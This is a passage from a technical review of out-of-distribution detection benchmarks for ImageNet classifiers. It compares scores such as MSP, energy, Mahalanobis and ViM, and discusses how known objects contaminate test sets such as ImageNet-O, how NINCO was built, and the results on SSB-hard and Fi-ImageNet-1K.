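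ViM assumes that the features of known images lie close to a flat subspace, and that residuals and logits should have roughly equal weight. Wang and colleagues found that changing the weight $\alpha$ could improve results on one test set, but that it was hard to improve results on all the test sets at once.

They compared ViM with other scores on a BiT network trained only on ImageNet-1K. These are the FPR95 results on ImageNet-O, plants from iNaturalist, the OpenImage-O collection that they introduced in the same paper, and textures:

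| Score | ImageNet-O | Plants | OpenImage-O | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 96.9% | 64.1% | 73.7% | 76.7% |
| Energy | 96.4% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 73.9% |
| KL-matching | 86.7% | 33.3% | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| Residual alone | 65.5% | 80.4% | 67.9% | 11.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 70.1% | 65.0% | 64.3% | 14.1% |
| ViM | 61.5% | 55.7% | 44.0% | 4.7% |

MSP and energy did worse than random guessing on ImageNet-O, while the three scores that use features directly did much better. The filter used to build ImageNet-O works against MSP, so it probably exaggerates this gap. On the unfiltered plant images, the residual score alone did worse than MSP, and KL-matching beat every feature-based score.

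The size of the residual helps explain these differences. It averaged 4.7 on plants, 5.0 on OpenImage-O, 5.2 on ImageNet-O and 8.2 on textures, and detection with the residual score improved in the same order. The plants may differ from known classes mainly within the principal subspace. ViM did better than either energy or the residual alone on all four sets, so each of the two contributed information that the other lacked.

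On ImageNet-O, a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K had an FPR95 of 65% with MSP, 41% with energy, and 37% with either ViM or Mahalanobis. ImageNet-O is a less informative test for this model because of its pretraining data.

### Black, white and grey images

Good results on photographs don't guarantee that a detector can reject a blank image. Bitterwolf and colleagues created 17 synthetic tests, which they call unit tests. Each contains 400 simple images of one kind, such as all black, all white or random noise. A broken or covered camera could produce similar images. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images at the usual 95% threshold.

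ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. Cosine similarity and its relative version each failed several on only 7. Here are some of the results for a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K:

| Score | Black | White | Grey | Single colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cosine similarity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
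| ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Detection results depend on the network as well as the score. On a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis distance rejected every black, white and grey image. On the same network, ViM rejected the black images but accepted all the white ones and 46% of the grey ones.

Müller and Hein attribute the Mahalanobis failures to short feature vectors. An image with little variation in colour activates few features strongly, so its feature vector is often short and its Mahalanobis distance small. Consistent with this explanation, normalising the feature vectors reduced the number of failed tests from 5 to 0 on a ConvNeXtV2, from 10 to 0 on SwinV2, and from 14 to 0 on a ViT pretrained with image-text data. Cosine similarity avoids the problem because it does not depend on vector length.

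Short feature vectors may also explain ViM's failures. If an image's features were zero after ViM's shift of the origin, all 1,000 logits and the residual would be 0. With nothing subtracted from the energy, the score would be ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A typical known image scores only slightly above 0, because its extra logit is about as large as its largest ordinary one. An image with all-zero features could therefore score as more familiar than a clear photograph of a known object. Real black images don't produce exactly these features, but the formula gives high scores to any features close to them.

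Adding or subtracting a second score therefore doesn't always make a detector safer, because an extreme value in one score can cancel a warning from the other. In the zero-feature example, the energy of 6.9 would be a warning for a network whose known images average 17, but the missing residual outweighs it.

Alternatively, a detector can keep the scores separate and reject an image if either falls below its own threshold. To accept at least 95% of known images overall, each score could use a threshold that accepts 97.5%. On the ConvNeXt, MSP could then reject the blank images that the Mahalanobis distance accepts. However, each threshold is more lenient than it would be if the score were used alone, so the detector may accept some unfamiliar photographs that one score would have rejected at 95%.

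This only works if the scores miss different images. For another of the synthetic patterns, the same ConvNeXt accepted 60.5% of images with MSP and 87.5% with the Mahalanobis distance. At these thresholds, a detector that required both scores to pass would still accept at least 48% of the images, because MSP rejects 39.5% and the Mahalanobis distance rejects 12.5%, for a combined total of at most 52%.

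## Known objects hidden in test images that should contain none

All the ImageNet-O results so far were calculated as if none of its 2,000 photographs showed an object from the 1,000 known classes. If a photograph does show one, a detector is right to accept it, but this counts as a mistake and raises the detector's FPR95. Bitterwolf and colleagues call this problem ID contamination. They found it in all eleven of the popular test sets they examined, and in ImageNet-O it affects about one photograph in five.

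### How known objects get in

Contamination is categorical when a supposedly unfamiliar class is a known class, or part of one, under another name. ImageNet-O contains photographs from the class "pickle", but ImageNet-1K has a class for cucumbers. ImageNet-O also contains analytical balances, which are a type of scale, and ImageNet-1K has a class for scales. Places, a set of 50 kinds of scene often used as OOD images, includes hayfields and cornfields, although hay and corn are both ImageNet-1K classes.

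Contamination is incidental when the class is new but a known object also appears in the picture. Photographs of table knives often show a plate, and close-ups of striped textures often show a zebra. Carefully comparing the two lists of classes can reveal categorical contamination, but finding incidental contamination requires looking at every picture.

ImageNet-O's images come from ImageNet-21K, with only the photographs filed under ImageNet-1K's 1,000 known classes removed. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from broad terms to narrow ones, and ImageNet-21K has classes at many levels of the tree. Deleting "vulture" leaves the narrower class "king vulture", whose photographs all show vultures. A broader class can also remain, and some of its photographs may show a known object.

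Some overlaps don't appear in the WordNet tree. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any other class of dog, but its photographs mostly show German shepherds, which are a known class. "Alley cat" similarly overlaps with the known classes of cat. A program that deleted every class above or below a known one would therefore still miss these overlaps and all the incidental objects.

Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that building a clean and difficult test set requires checking the images by hand. A program that checked them would need to recognise known objects in difficult pictures, which is the ability the test is meant to measure.

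### The audit

Bitterwolf and colleagues took 400 random images from each test set and looked for objects from any of the 1,000 classes. They excluded unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample. In ImageNet-O, 20.2% of the remaining images contained a known object. The share was 59.5% for Places and 57.0% for Species. Species is a collection of wildlife photographs, and its largest group, fungi, mostly coincides with the known class "mushroom".

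With a sample of 400, the margin of error for ImageNet-O is about four percentage points, so the true share is probably between 16% and 24%. The samples are too small to tell whether Places or Species is more contaminated, but the best and worst sets differ by far more than the margin of error. Only 4.9% of images in OpenImage-O were contaminated, probably because its creators had people check the images, and 2.5% were in a set of plant photographs from iNaturalist.

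ImageNet-O had the lowest contamination of the five test sets drawn from ImageNet-21K. Its hand check evidently removed many images of known objects, even though its filter favoured photographs that a network confidently gave a known label. Contamination was 38.2% in the images used in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, which criticised ImageNet-O's filter as biased.

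The 20.2% figure applies when all 1,000 classes count as known. The original ImageNet-O test treats only 200 as known, so a plate beside a table knife is contamination only if plates are among the 200. The contaminated share of the same images therefore can't be higher than 20.2% in that test and may well be lower.

### How contamination penalises better classifiers

Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the effect with two classifiers scored by MSP, a vision transformer (ViT) and a weaker ResNet-50. One test photograph shows a flying fox, a large bat outside the known classes, with oranges in the background. The ViT recognised the oranges with confidence above its 95% threshold and accepted the photograph, which counted as an error. The ResNet-50 labelled the photograph a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was below the threshold, so it rejected the photograph and this counted as a success.

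Another photograph shows a desert road, empty except for a pole. The ViT identified the pole, a known class, and was again penalised. The ResNet-50 did not recognise any known object with high confidence, so its output counted as a correct rejection.

Enough photographs contaminated with known objects can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a test has 80 clean photographs and 20 contaminated ones. Detector A accepts 10 of the clean photographs and 5 of the contaminated ones, for a measured error rate of 15%. Detector B accepts 5 of the clean photographs and 19 of the contaminated ones, for a rate of 24%. B makes half as many real mistakes on the clean photographs and correctly accepts nearly all the contaminated ones, but it ranks below A.

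Contamination also distorts comparisons between detection scores computed from the same classifier. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, a ViT's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore made the Mahalanobis distance look worse relative to MSP than it was. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the errors counted on Species were photographs that contained known objects.

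Contaminated images could explain small differences between detection scores on ImageNet-O. If two scores performed equally well on the clean photographs, but one accepted 40% of the contaminated ones and the other accepted 60%, their FPR95 on the full set would differ by about four points. LogitGap's 3.5-point advantage over MSP with CLIP is small enough to have arisen this way, although the published figures don't show that it did.

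### Results before and after cleaning

Bitterwolf and colleagues released the 2,715 clean images from their samples. Rozumnyi and colleagues used them to compare each full test set with its cleaned sample. The table gives the FPR95 of EVA02-L, the large transformer that did best on ImageNet-O, using the best of 21 scores for each set. SSB is the Semantic Shift Benchmark, whose easy and hard parts each contain 1,000 classes chosen by their distances in WordNet.

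| Test set | Contaminated | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample | Images in cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 383 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 368 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% | 309 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% | 288 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% | 208 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% | 151 |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% | 172 |
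| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 153 |

Cleaning lowered FPR95 on all eleven sets that Rozumnyi and colleagues compared, from an average of 22.6% to 12.2%. It also changed which sets looked difficult. SSB-easy and SSB-hard were three percentage points apart before cleaning and 17 apart after, so contamination had hidden most of the difference between them. Places and Textures looked harder than ImageNet-O before cleaning and easier after.

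Part of the improvement may come from picking the best of 21 scores on a few hundred images, which tends to favour a score that happened to do well on those images. The best score also changed between the full and cleaned versions of several sets. On ImageNet-O, Mahalanobis++ was best both times, so both figures are for the same detector.

Those two figures, together with the audit, make it possible to estimate how EVA02-L treated the contaminated photographs in ImageNet-O. Rozumnyi and colleagues don't report this breakdown, so what follows is a calculation from their figures. It assumes that the cleaned sample is typical of all the clean photographs, and it leaves out the few unclear ones. If $a$ is the share of contaminated photographs that the detector accepted, then

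$$18.0\% = 0.202 \times a + 0.798 \times 12.3\%$$

This gives an $a$ of about 40%. Contaminated photographs account for 8.2 of the 18.0 points, so roughly 45% of the errors counted against the detector were probably not errors under the rule that Bitterwolf and colleagues apply.

An ideal detector would reject every clean photograph and treat the contaminated ones like any other images of known objects, accepting 95% of them. Its FPR95 on the full set would be 0.202 × 95%, or about 19%. EVA02-L's 18.0% is slightly better than the ideal, but only because it wrongly rejected most of the contaminated photographs. If it accepted 95% of them and performed the same on the clean ones, its FPR95 would rise to 29%. Results on the full set therefore stop being a useful guide to progress at about the level the best detectors have already reached.

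The estimates are rough because the cleaned sample is small. An FPR95 of 12.3% on 309 photographs means that the detector accepted 38 of them. Rozumnyi and colleagues give the standard error of such a figure as

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true rate and $n$ the number of images. Here it is about 1.9 points, so the rate for all the clean photographs could plausibly be anywhere from 8.6% to 16.0%. The detector would then have accepted between 26% and 55% of the contaminated photographs, and these would make up between 29% and 62% of the counted errors. The uncertainty about the contaminated share matters less. If it were 16% or 24% instead of 20.2%, the estimate of 45% would move by only about three points.

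Even the upper estimate of 55% is far below the 95% of ordinary known images that the detector accepts. The known objects in ImageNet-O may often be small, partly hidden or untypical of their class. The gap is larger for the images from the 2023 benchmarking framework. EVA02-L had an FPR95 of only 13.8% on the full set, although 38.2% of the audited images were contaminated. Even if every image it accepted had contained a known object, it would have accepted only about 36% of the contaminated ones. The harm from contamination therefore depends on how easily the classifier can recognize the known objects, as well as on how many images contain one.

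### How NINCO was made

Cleaned samples of a few hundred images are too small for detailed comparisons, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", with 5,879 photographs in 64 classes. They chose varied and difficult classes because it is impossible to randomly sample everything a classifier might be given. An average over NINCO's classes therefore does not estimate how often a detector would fail in use.

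Thirty-five of the classes, more than half, came from Species, even though it was heavily contaminated. Seven came from a collection of food photographs, ten from new downloads, and the rest from collections of objects and scenes. Only one, "bagpipe", came from ImageNet-21K.

Bitterwolf and colleagues first checked that each candidate class was outside ImageNet-1K. An ImageNet-1K class can have several names that don't mean quite the same thing. The orangutan class, for example, also has the scientific name *Pongo pygmaeus*, which refers only to the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan would therefore be unfamiliar under the scientific name, even though it fits the ordinary English one. They excluded any candidate that fitted even one of a known class's names. They accepted the northern elephant seal as different from the known class "sea lion", partly because it lacks the external ears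 that sea lions have.

They then inspected every photograph themselves instead of hiring outside labellers. To help them remember the 1,000 classes, they displayed a ViT's five most likely labels beside each picture. They removed a photograph if any known object was even partly visible, or if they couldn't decide whether one was. They also removed photographs in which the new object was missing, such as wildlife pictures that showed only an animal's tracks or remains.

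Showing the checkers a ViT's predicted labels could slightly favour similar ViTs. When the model recognised an obscure known object, the checkers were more likely to notice it and remove the photograph, which would otherwise have counted against that model. Photographs of objects that only a different network could recognise were more likely to stay in the set and count against that network. Any effect is probably small because the checkers also examined the pictures themselves, but it is a reason to have even a carefully cleaned set checked independently.

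### Unfamiliar objects among the known images

Detection tests for ImageNet also contain the opposite error, because they usually take their known images from the ImageNet-1K validation set, and some of its 50,000 photographs don't show any of the 1,000 classes. If a detector rejects one of these, the test counts a false alarm even though the detector was right.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set and called the result ReImageNet. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes, with suggestions from image models, and drew a box around each known object. They could also mark an object as "Not sure" or a picture as "None of ImageNet classes", and were told to prefer "Not sure" if they had any doubt.

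About 12% of the original labels were wrong. Most of these errors don't affect detection, because a terrier labelled as the wrong breed is still a known object, but images with no known object do. Rozumnyi and colleagues count 2,597 images with no class in ReImageNet, of which 2,123 were marked uncertain and 474 were marked as containing none of the classes. Volkov and colleagues report that about 3.8% of images, or 1,886, contain no known object. They were still revising their labels, which may explain the difference.

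Rozumnyi and colleagues then reviewed all 2,597 images. For each image, annotators had a description from the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and lists of known classes that look similar to the labelled class or are easily confused with it. They identified one fish originally labelled "electric ray" as a Denison barb. Two annotators judged each image separately. If they disagreed, a third joined them, and the image got a verdict only if all three agreed.

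| ReImageNet's mark | OOD | ID | Ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known class | 205 | 197 | 72 | 474 |
| Uncertain | 450 | 765 | 908 | 2,123 |
| Total | 655 | 962 | 980 | 2,597 |

Only a quarter of the unassigned images were clearly unfamiliar, and more than a third contained a known object. Even among the images that annotators had marked as containing no known class, nearly as many were ID as OOD. Trained people with good tools can therefore wrongly conclude that an image contains none of 1,000 classes, and a single round of checking may have left some known objects in NINCO too.

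The review also suggests that unlabelled images can't simply be counted as OOD. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), an earlier study by the group behind ReImageNet, reports that about 5% of the images in 625 classes had no correct label. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), another relabelling project left about 6% of the validation set unlabelled because the images were ambiguous. If those images resemble the ones in the review, most of them are not clearly OOD.

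The 655 confirmed images are 1.3% of the validation set, so this error affects FPR95 much less than contamination in the OOD images does. With 50,000 known images, a 95% threshold rejects 2,500. If a detector correctly rejected all 655 unfamiliar images, it would reject only 1,845 of the other 49,345. The threshold would then accept 96.3% of these instead of 95%, making it slightly too lenient and letting more OOD images through. In practice the shift is smaller, because detectors wrongly accept most of the 655.

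Rozumnyi and colleagues removed the 655 OOD images and the 980 ambiguous ones from their known set, leaving 48,365. They turned the 655 into a separate test of closely related classes, Fi-ImageNet-1K.

### Pictures with known and unknown objects

Whether the flying fox with the oranges is contaminated depends on the definition of OOD. It is contaminated under the strict rule that Bitterwolf et al. and Rozumnyi et al. apply. This rule suits a classifier meant to name something in the picture, because "orange" is a correct answer and there is no reason to withhold it. The rule also avoids having to decide which object is the main one.

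But a person who wants to know what animal is in the photograph would get the answer "orange" from the ViT, with no warning. The ResNet-50 is more useful to that person because it rejects the image, even though it mistook the bat for a monkey. Under the rule, a trivial detail can also make a picture count as familiar. ImageNet-1K has classes for T-shirts, socks and wool, so a photograph of an unfamiliar machine would be ID if its operator's T-shirt were visible.

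The rule is also hard to apply consistently. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to label every known object they could find. The annotators found objects only a few dozen pixels across, which they could recognise only by zooming in and using the context. In a photograph of a balloon, for instance, they found a tiny minivan and its wheels. The labels depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the team changed the instructions to cover only objects that stand out on first viewing.

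Volkov and colleagues found more than one known class in 33.3% of validation images, while four earlier relabelling projects reported between 11.0% and 21.6%. They attribute their higher figure to starting with an exhaustive search. The contamination rates in the audit probably also depend on how thoroughly the checkers searched, so the 20.2% for ImageNet-O is best read as the result of one careful search under a strict rule. ReImageNet's annotators marked 197 images as having no known class that the later reviewers counted as ID, and the difference in rules may also explain some of these disagreements.

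Another possible rule is to judge a picture by its most prominent object, which would make the flying fox OOD. ReImageNet already marks objects as dominant if a person notices them immediately, whatever their size, so a small hockey puck can be dominant and a doormat that fills most of the picture may not be. However, Volkov and colleagues call dominance subjective and note that many photographs contain several similarly prominent objects.

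Bitterwolf and colleagues avoided the dispute by leaving mixed pictures out of NINCO. A photograph that shows a new object and no known one is OOD under either rule, so a detector that accepts it is wrong under both. Some contaminated photographs in ImageNet-O, such as those of pickles, are ID under both rules if a pickle counts as a cucumber, but others are ID only under the strict rule. The estimate that 45% of EVA02-L's counted errors were not real errors would therefore be lower if only prominent objects counted.

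Test sets that leave out mixed pictures don't measure how detectors handle them. Such pictures are probably common in practice, and the familiarity hypothesis implies that detectors will handle them badly. If a picture contains oranges, which are a known class, and a bat, which is not, a single score for the whole picture can't express both facts. A system would have to locate the objects and score each one separately, which is a different task from the one that ImageNet-O and NINCO test.

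## How well detection works on clean images of closely related classes

Results on ImageNet-O now vary widely between networks. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 scores on each network, and the lowest FPR95 was 69.2% for ResNet-50, 38.4% for the transformer SwinV2-B, 22.7% for the large convolutional network ConvNeXtV2-L, and 18.0% for EVA02-L. The real error rates are probably lower, because about a fifth of the photographs contain a known object.

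These figures can't be compared with the AUPR scores in the original ImageNet-O paper, where ResNet-50 scored slightly below chance. The original test treated 200 classes as known and used MSP. Rozumnyi and colleagues treated all 1,000 classes as known, used whichever score worked best, and used a ResNet-50 with different weights. That ResNet-50's best AUROC was 79.5%, well above chance, but any of the three changes could explain the difference.

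The number of known classes can by itself strongly affect detection. When Liang and colleagues reduced it from 1,000 to 100 for CLIP, MSP's FPR95 on NINCO fell from 80% to 50%, a drop similar to the one on ImageNet-O.

Choosing the best of 21 scores on the test images also inflates every result, because the designers of a real system have to choose a score before they know which unfamiliar images will turn up. ConvNeXtV2-L and EVA02-L have a further advantage because both were trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-O's photographs.

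### The best score depends on the network

NINCO allows a fairer comparison of detection scores because people checked all its photographs for objects from known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues published results for each score on each of 26 networks, averaged over NINCO's 64 classes, so a class with 31 photographs counts as much as one with 100.

For ViT-B-384, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, FPR95 was 51.9% with MSP, 36.9% with energy and 27.5% with the Mahalanobis distance. The nearest-neighbour score did worse than MSP, at 62.7%. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores use the same features, so the 35-point gap comes from how they measure distance.

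The order is different on other networks. The first four networks in this table were trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K, and the ResNet-50 only on ImageNet-1K. BiT-m is a variant of ResNet, and DeiT3-B is another transformer.

| Score | ViT-B-384 | SwinV2-B | BiT-m | DeiT3-B-384 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.9% | 51.1% | 67.8% | 61.8% | 72.4% |
| Energy | 36.9% | 40.0% | 63.2% | 56.3% | 77.9% |
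| ReAct | 38.5% | **37.4%** | 57.1% | 51.6% | 97.4% |
| Mahalanobis | **27.5%** | 62.8% | 50.0% | 53.9% | 85.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.2% | 53.8% | 45.1% | 48.8% | 69.5% |
| ViM | 32.6% | 54.8% | **40.7%** | 56.9% | 78.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.7% | 61.9% | 58.0% | 53.4% | 77.9% |
| Relative cosine | 45.0% | 48.2% | 54.4% | **47.7%** | **62.1%** |

Four different scores rank first on at least one of these five networks. The Mahalanobis distance is the best score for the ViT but the worst in the table for SwinV2-B, whose feature vectors vary widely in length. A comparison of scores therefore means little without specifying the network.

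Relative Mahalanobis distance and relative cosine similarity are reasonable default scores for a network that nobody has tested. They beat MSP on 22 and 23 of the 26 networks, respectively. Their average FPR95 across all 26 was 55% and 56%, compared with 63% for MSP. Relative cosine similarity is probably safer, because it failed far fewer of the tests with blank and synthetic images.

Some rankings also changed on clean images. On the older, contaminated test sets, ViM was the best score for ViT-B-384 and the relative Mahalanobis distance came sixth. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance came first and the relative version second. Among networks scored by MSP, transformers pretrained on image-text data did best on the older sets, but a ConvNeXt-B beat them on NINCO. Some of these changes may be due to the different mix of classes, since NINCO is not a cleaned copy of the older sets.

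### Results for individual classes

The ViT's average of 27.5% with the Mahalanobis distance describes most of the 64 classes poorly. In 29 classes, the detector accepted fewer than 10% of the photographs, and in seven of those it accepted none. In 17 other classes, it accepted more than half. Only five classes were within five percentage points of the average.

Here are some of the FPR95 results for the ViT and for a ConvNeXt-B, which was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K:

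| Class | ViT, MSP | ViT, Mahalanobis | ConvNeXt, MSP | ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 100% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Cat-faced spider | 90% | 91% | 78% | 87% |
| Donut | 81% | 84% | 76% | 77% |
| Chicken quesadilla | 86% | 73% | 85% | 83% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 67% | 69% | 72% | 75% |
| High heels | 47% | 80% | 41% | 49% |
| Long-tailed silverfish | 59% | 8% | 35% | 92% |
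| Fries | 38% | 3% | 67% | 82% |
| Gramophone | 7% | 0% | 0% | 88% |

In most of the worst failures, the unfamiliar class looks very similar to a known one. The networks often mistook fur seals for sea lions, cat-faced spiders for barn spiders, donuts for bagels, quesadillas for burritos, and spaghetti bolognese for carbonara.

The fur seal photographs contain enough information to tell the animals from sea lions. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave these photographs to a ViT trained to classify all the classes in ImageNet-21K, which include fur seals. It labelled 92% of the photographs correctly and only 6% as sea lions. ImageNet-1K has no fur seal class, so training on it doesn't require a network to learn the difference.

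Other failures depend more on the score or the network than on the class. With the ConvNeXt, MSP rejected every gramophone image, while the Mahalanobis distance accepted 88% of them. With the ViT, nearest neighbours accepted 99% of the photographs of fries, and the Mahalanobis distance only 3%. Even with the ViT, where the Mahalanobis distance was much better on average, it did worse than MSP on eight classes, most clearly on high heels.

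An average can also improve without any progress on the hardest classes. MaxLogit lowered the ViT's average from 51.9% to 37.8%, but it still accepted more than 85% of the photographs in nine classes, as many as with MSP. Its advantage came mainly from classes that were already easier. The Mahalanobis distance accepted more than 85% in only two classes, so it helped with some of the hard ones.

For this reason, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the result for each class as well as the average. Someone building a system to identify marine mammals needs to know how well detection works on fur seals, and a good result on gramophones doesn't make up for a poor one there. Results by class also make it easier to notice when a new score improves detection for only a few kinds of image.

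### SSB-hard

OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, combines NINCO with SSB-hard to measure near-OOD detection for ImageNet-1K. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images and is the half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark whose classes lie close to known ones in WordNet. Detectors do much worse on SSB-hard than on NINCO. For example, EVA02-L with the best of 21 detection scores had an FPR95 of 33.1% on SSB-hard and 16.9% on NINCO.

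Contamination accounts for part of this difference, because 41.6% of the SSB-hard images in the audit contained a known object. An ideal detector that accepts 95% of known objects would therefore have an FPR95 of about 40% on SSB-hard. Averaged with 0% on NINCO, its near-OOD result would be about 20%. A detector could get a lower result only by wrongly rejecting more of the images that contain known objects.

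EVA02-L's 24.0% on the clean images has a margin of error of about six points, so SSB-hard is probably still somewhat harder than NINCO after cleaning. The gap is much smaller than on the full set.

Methods that work well on more distant classes may not help on SSB-hard. Using ResNet-50, Guglielmo and Masana found that adding RAS to the energy score raised AUROC by 4.8 points on plants and 3.5 points on NINCO, but lowered it by 0.8 points on SSB-hard.

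They also tested 22 methods in a stricter setting, where pictures of known objects with an altered appearance count as in-distribution. No method had an FPR95 below 84% on SSB-hard. On plants, ASH had an FPR95 of 37%, compared with 62% for MSP, but both had 84% on SSB-hard. Contamination may hide some progress here, because a score that accepts more known objects will also accept more of the contaminated images.

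### Fi-ImageNet-1K

Fi-ImageNet-1K is a much harder test, made from mistakes in ImageNet. ImageNet's creators searched the web for the names of each class and had people check whether the pictures fitted the definition. Some pictures of other things passed this check. Fi-ImageNet-1K consists of the 655 such pictures that Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed among ReImageNet's unassigned images. Each has a specific name for the object it shows.

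The 655 images cover 522 classes, and 58% of the images show animals. The annotators marked 358 images (55%) as fine-grained, meaning that the object belongs to a class closely related to the one on the original label. Examples include a tayra labelled as a weasel, a black-footed cat labelled as a lynx, and a concert tuba labelled as a French horn.

The other 297 images show things that are less closely related to their labels. A cloud-filled sky had the label "wool", a small waterfall had the label "valley", and a hexagonal pattern had the label "honeycomb". These pictures resemble the known class in material, shape or setting. Fi-ImageNet-1K has only 1.25 images per class on average, too few for the class-by-class analysis that NINCO allows.

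This table gives the lowest FPR95 among 21 scores for each network and test set. ImageNet-OOD is a hand-checked set of 31,802 photographs from ImageNet-21K. The NINCO results differ from the earlier ones partly because they weight every photograph equally.

| Network | ImageNet-O | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | SSB-hard | Fi-ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.2% | 59.4% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
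| SwinV2-B | 38.4% | 32.0% | 36.5% | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 32.8% | 26.3% | 35.5% | 46.9% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B-384 | 31.9% | 24.2% | 33.5% | 49.9% | 69.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 30.6% | 29.3% | 40.7% | 48.5% | 68.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 22.7% | 17.0% | 25.7% | 41.8% | 67.8% |
| EVA02-L | 18.0% | 16.9% | 18.8% | 33.1% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 30.6% | 18.1% | 38.4% | 51.4% | 64.4% |

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 23 classifiers on Fi-ImageNet-1K. DINOv3-7B, with 6.7 billion parameters, did best but still accepted almost two thirds of the images. It learned its features from unlabeled images, and the researchers trained only a final layer on ImageNet-1K. With 655 images, the margin of error is almost four percentage points, so DINOv3-7B's lead over EVA02-L could easily be due to chance.

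Stronger networks have improved detection much less on Fi-ImageNet-1K than on the other tests. Between ResNet-50 and EVA02-L, FPR95 fell by only 15 points on Fi-ImageNet-1K, compared with 43 on NINCO.

Better detection scores also help less on Fi-ImageNet-1K than on NINCO. For ViT-B-384, the Mahalanobis distance was 24 points better than MSP on NINCO, but only 9 points better on Fi-ImageNet-1K, at 69.2% compared with 78.3% for MSP (lower is better). Energy had 74.5% and nearest neighbours 83.5% on Fi-ImageNet-1K. The four scores ranked in the same order on both sets, but their results were closer together on Fi-ImageNet-1K.

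The full results also show how much a detector's performance can depend on choosing its score after testing. For DINOv3-7B, the relative version of the normalised Mahalanobis distance gave the 64.4% in the table, while the plain version gave 74.8%. The Mahalanobis distance without normalisation gave 93.0%, barely better than an uninformative score. Someone who had to choose a score in advance might well have done at least ten points worse than the best result.

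The results look less poor when measured by AUROC. With EVA02-L and the normalised Mahalanobis distance, AUROC was 84%, meaning that a random known image scored higher than a random Fi-ImageNet-1K image 84% of the time, even though FPR95 was 65%. In the extreme case where every unfamiliar image scored just above the usual threshold, FPR95 would be 100% but AUROC would be about 95%.

Many of the Fi-ImageNet-1K images therefore score lower than a typical known image, but higher than the least recognisable known ones. Despite the high AUROC, a system that has to accept 95% of known images will also accept many of the Fi-ImageNet-1K images. A system that can reject more known images will detect more of the unfamiliar ones.

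### Why Fi-ImageNet-1K is so hard

Mistakes in checking are unlikely to explain this error rate. EVA02-L accepted about 426 of the 655 images. For its error rate to fall to the 16.9% it had on NINCO, about 380 of those images, or 58% of the whole set, would have to contain a known object that the annotators missed. Yet every image went through at least two independent reviews and got a specific name outside the 1,000 classes.

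The closeness of the classes explains some of the difficulty. Rozumnyi and colleagues separated fine-grained images from the others only in their results for image-text models. With MSP as the score, these models accepted on average 83% of the fine-grained images and 76% of the others, compared with 61% of the images in NINCO. So even the other images, such as skies and hexagonal patterns, were harder than those in NINCO, which also has many closely related classes.

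Results on SSB-hard also suggest that closely related classes alone do not make a test this hard. EVA02-L accepted 24% of SSB-hard's clean images, compared with 65% of Fi-ImageNet-1K. EVA02-L's training on ImageNet-21K complicates this comparison, because SSB-hard draws its classes from that collection.

DINOv3-7B, which was not trained on the ImageNet-21K labels, had an FPR95 of 51.4% on the full set. If it accepted contaminated images at least as often as clean ones, its error rate on the clean images was at most 51.4%, which is 13 points below its result on Fi-ImageNet-1K. However, WordNet measures closeness in meaning, so two classes can be near each other in the tree without looking alike.

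Another possible cause is that all of Fi-ImageNet-1K's images, known and unfamiliar, come from the ImageNet-1K validation set. More than half of NINCO's classes consist of wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, so a detector might respond to differences in style that have nothing to do with the object. Fi-ImageNet-1K has fewer such differences, though Rozumnyi and colleagues caution that a shared origin does not remove every difference in appearance.

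ImageNet-OOD provides a rough check, since its photographs also come from ImageNet and were checked by hand. Compared with its FPR95 on NINCO, ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet-1K, scored five points higher on ImageNet-OOD and 21 points higher on Fi-ImageNet-1K. For DINOv3-7B, the differences were 20 and 46 points. Even if the source of the images explained the whole difference between NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, more than half the gap between NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1K would remain for both networks.

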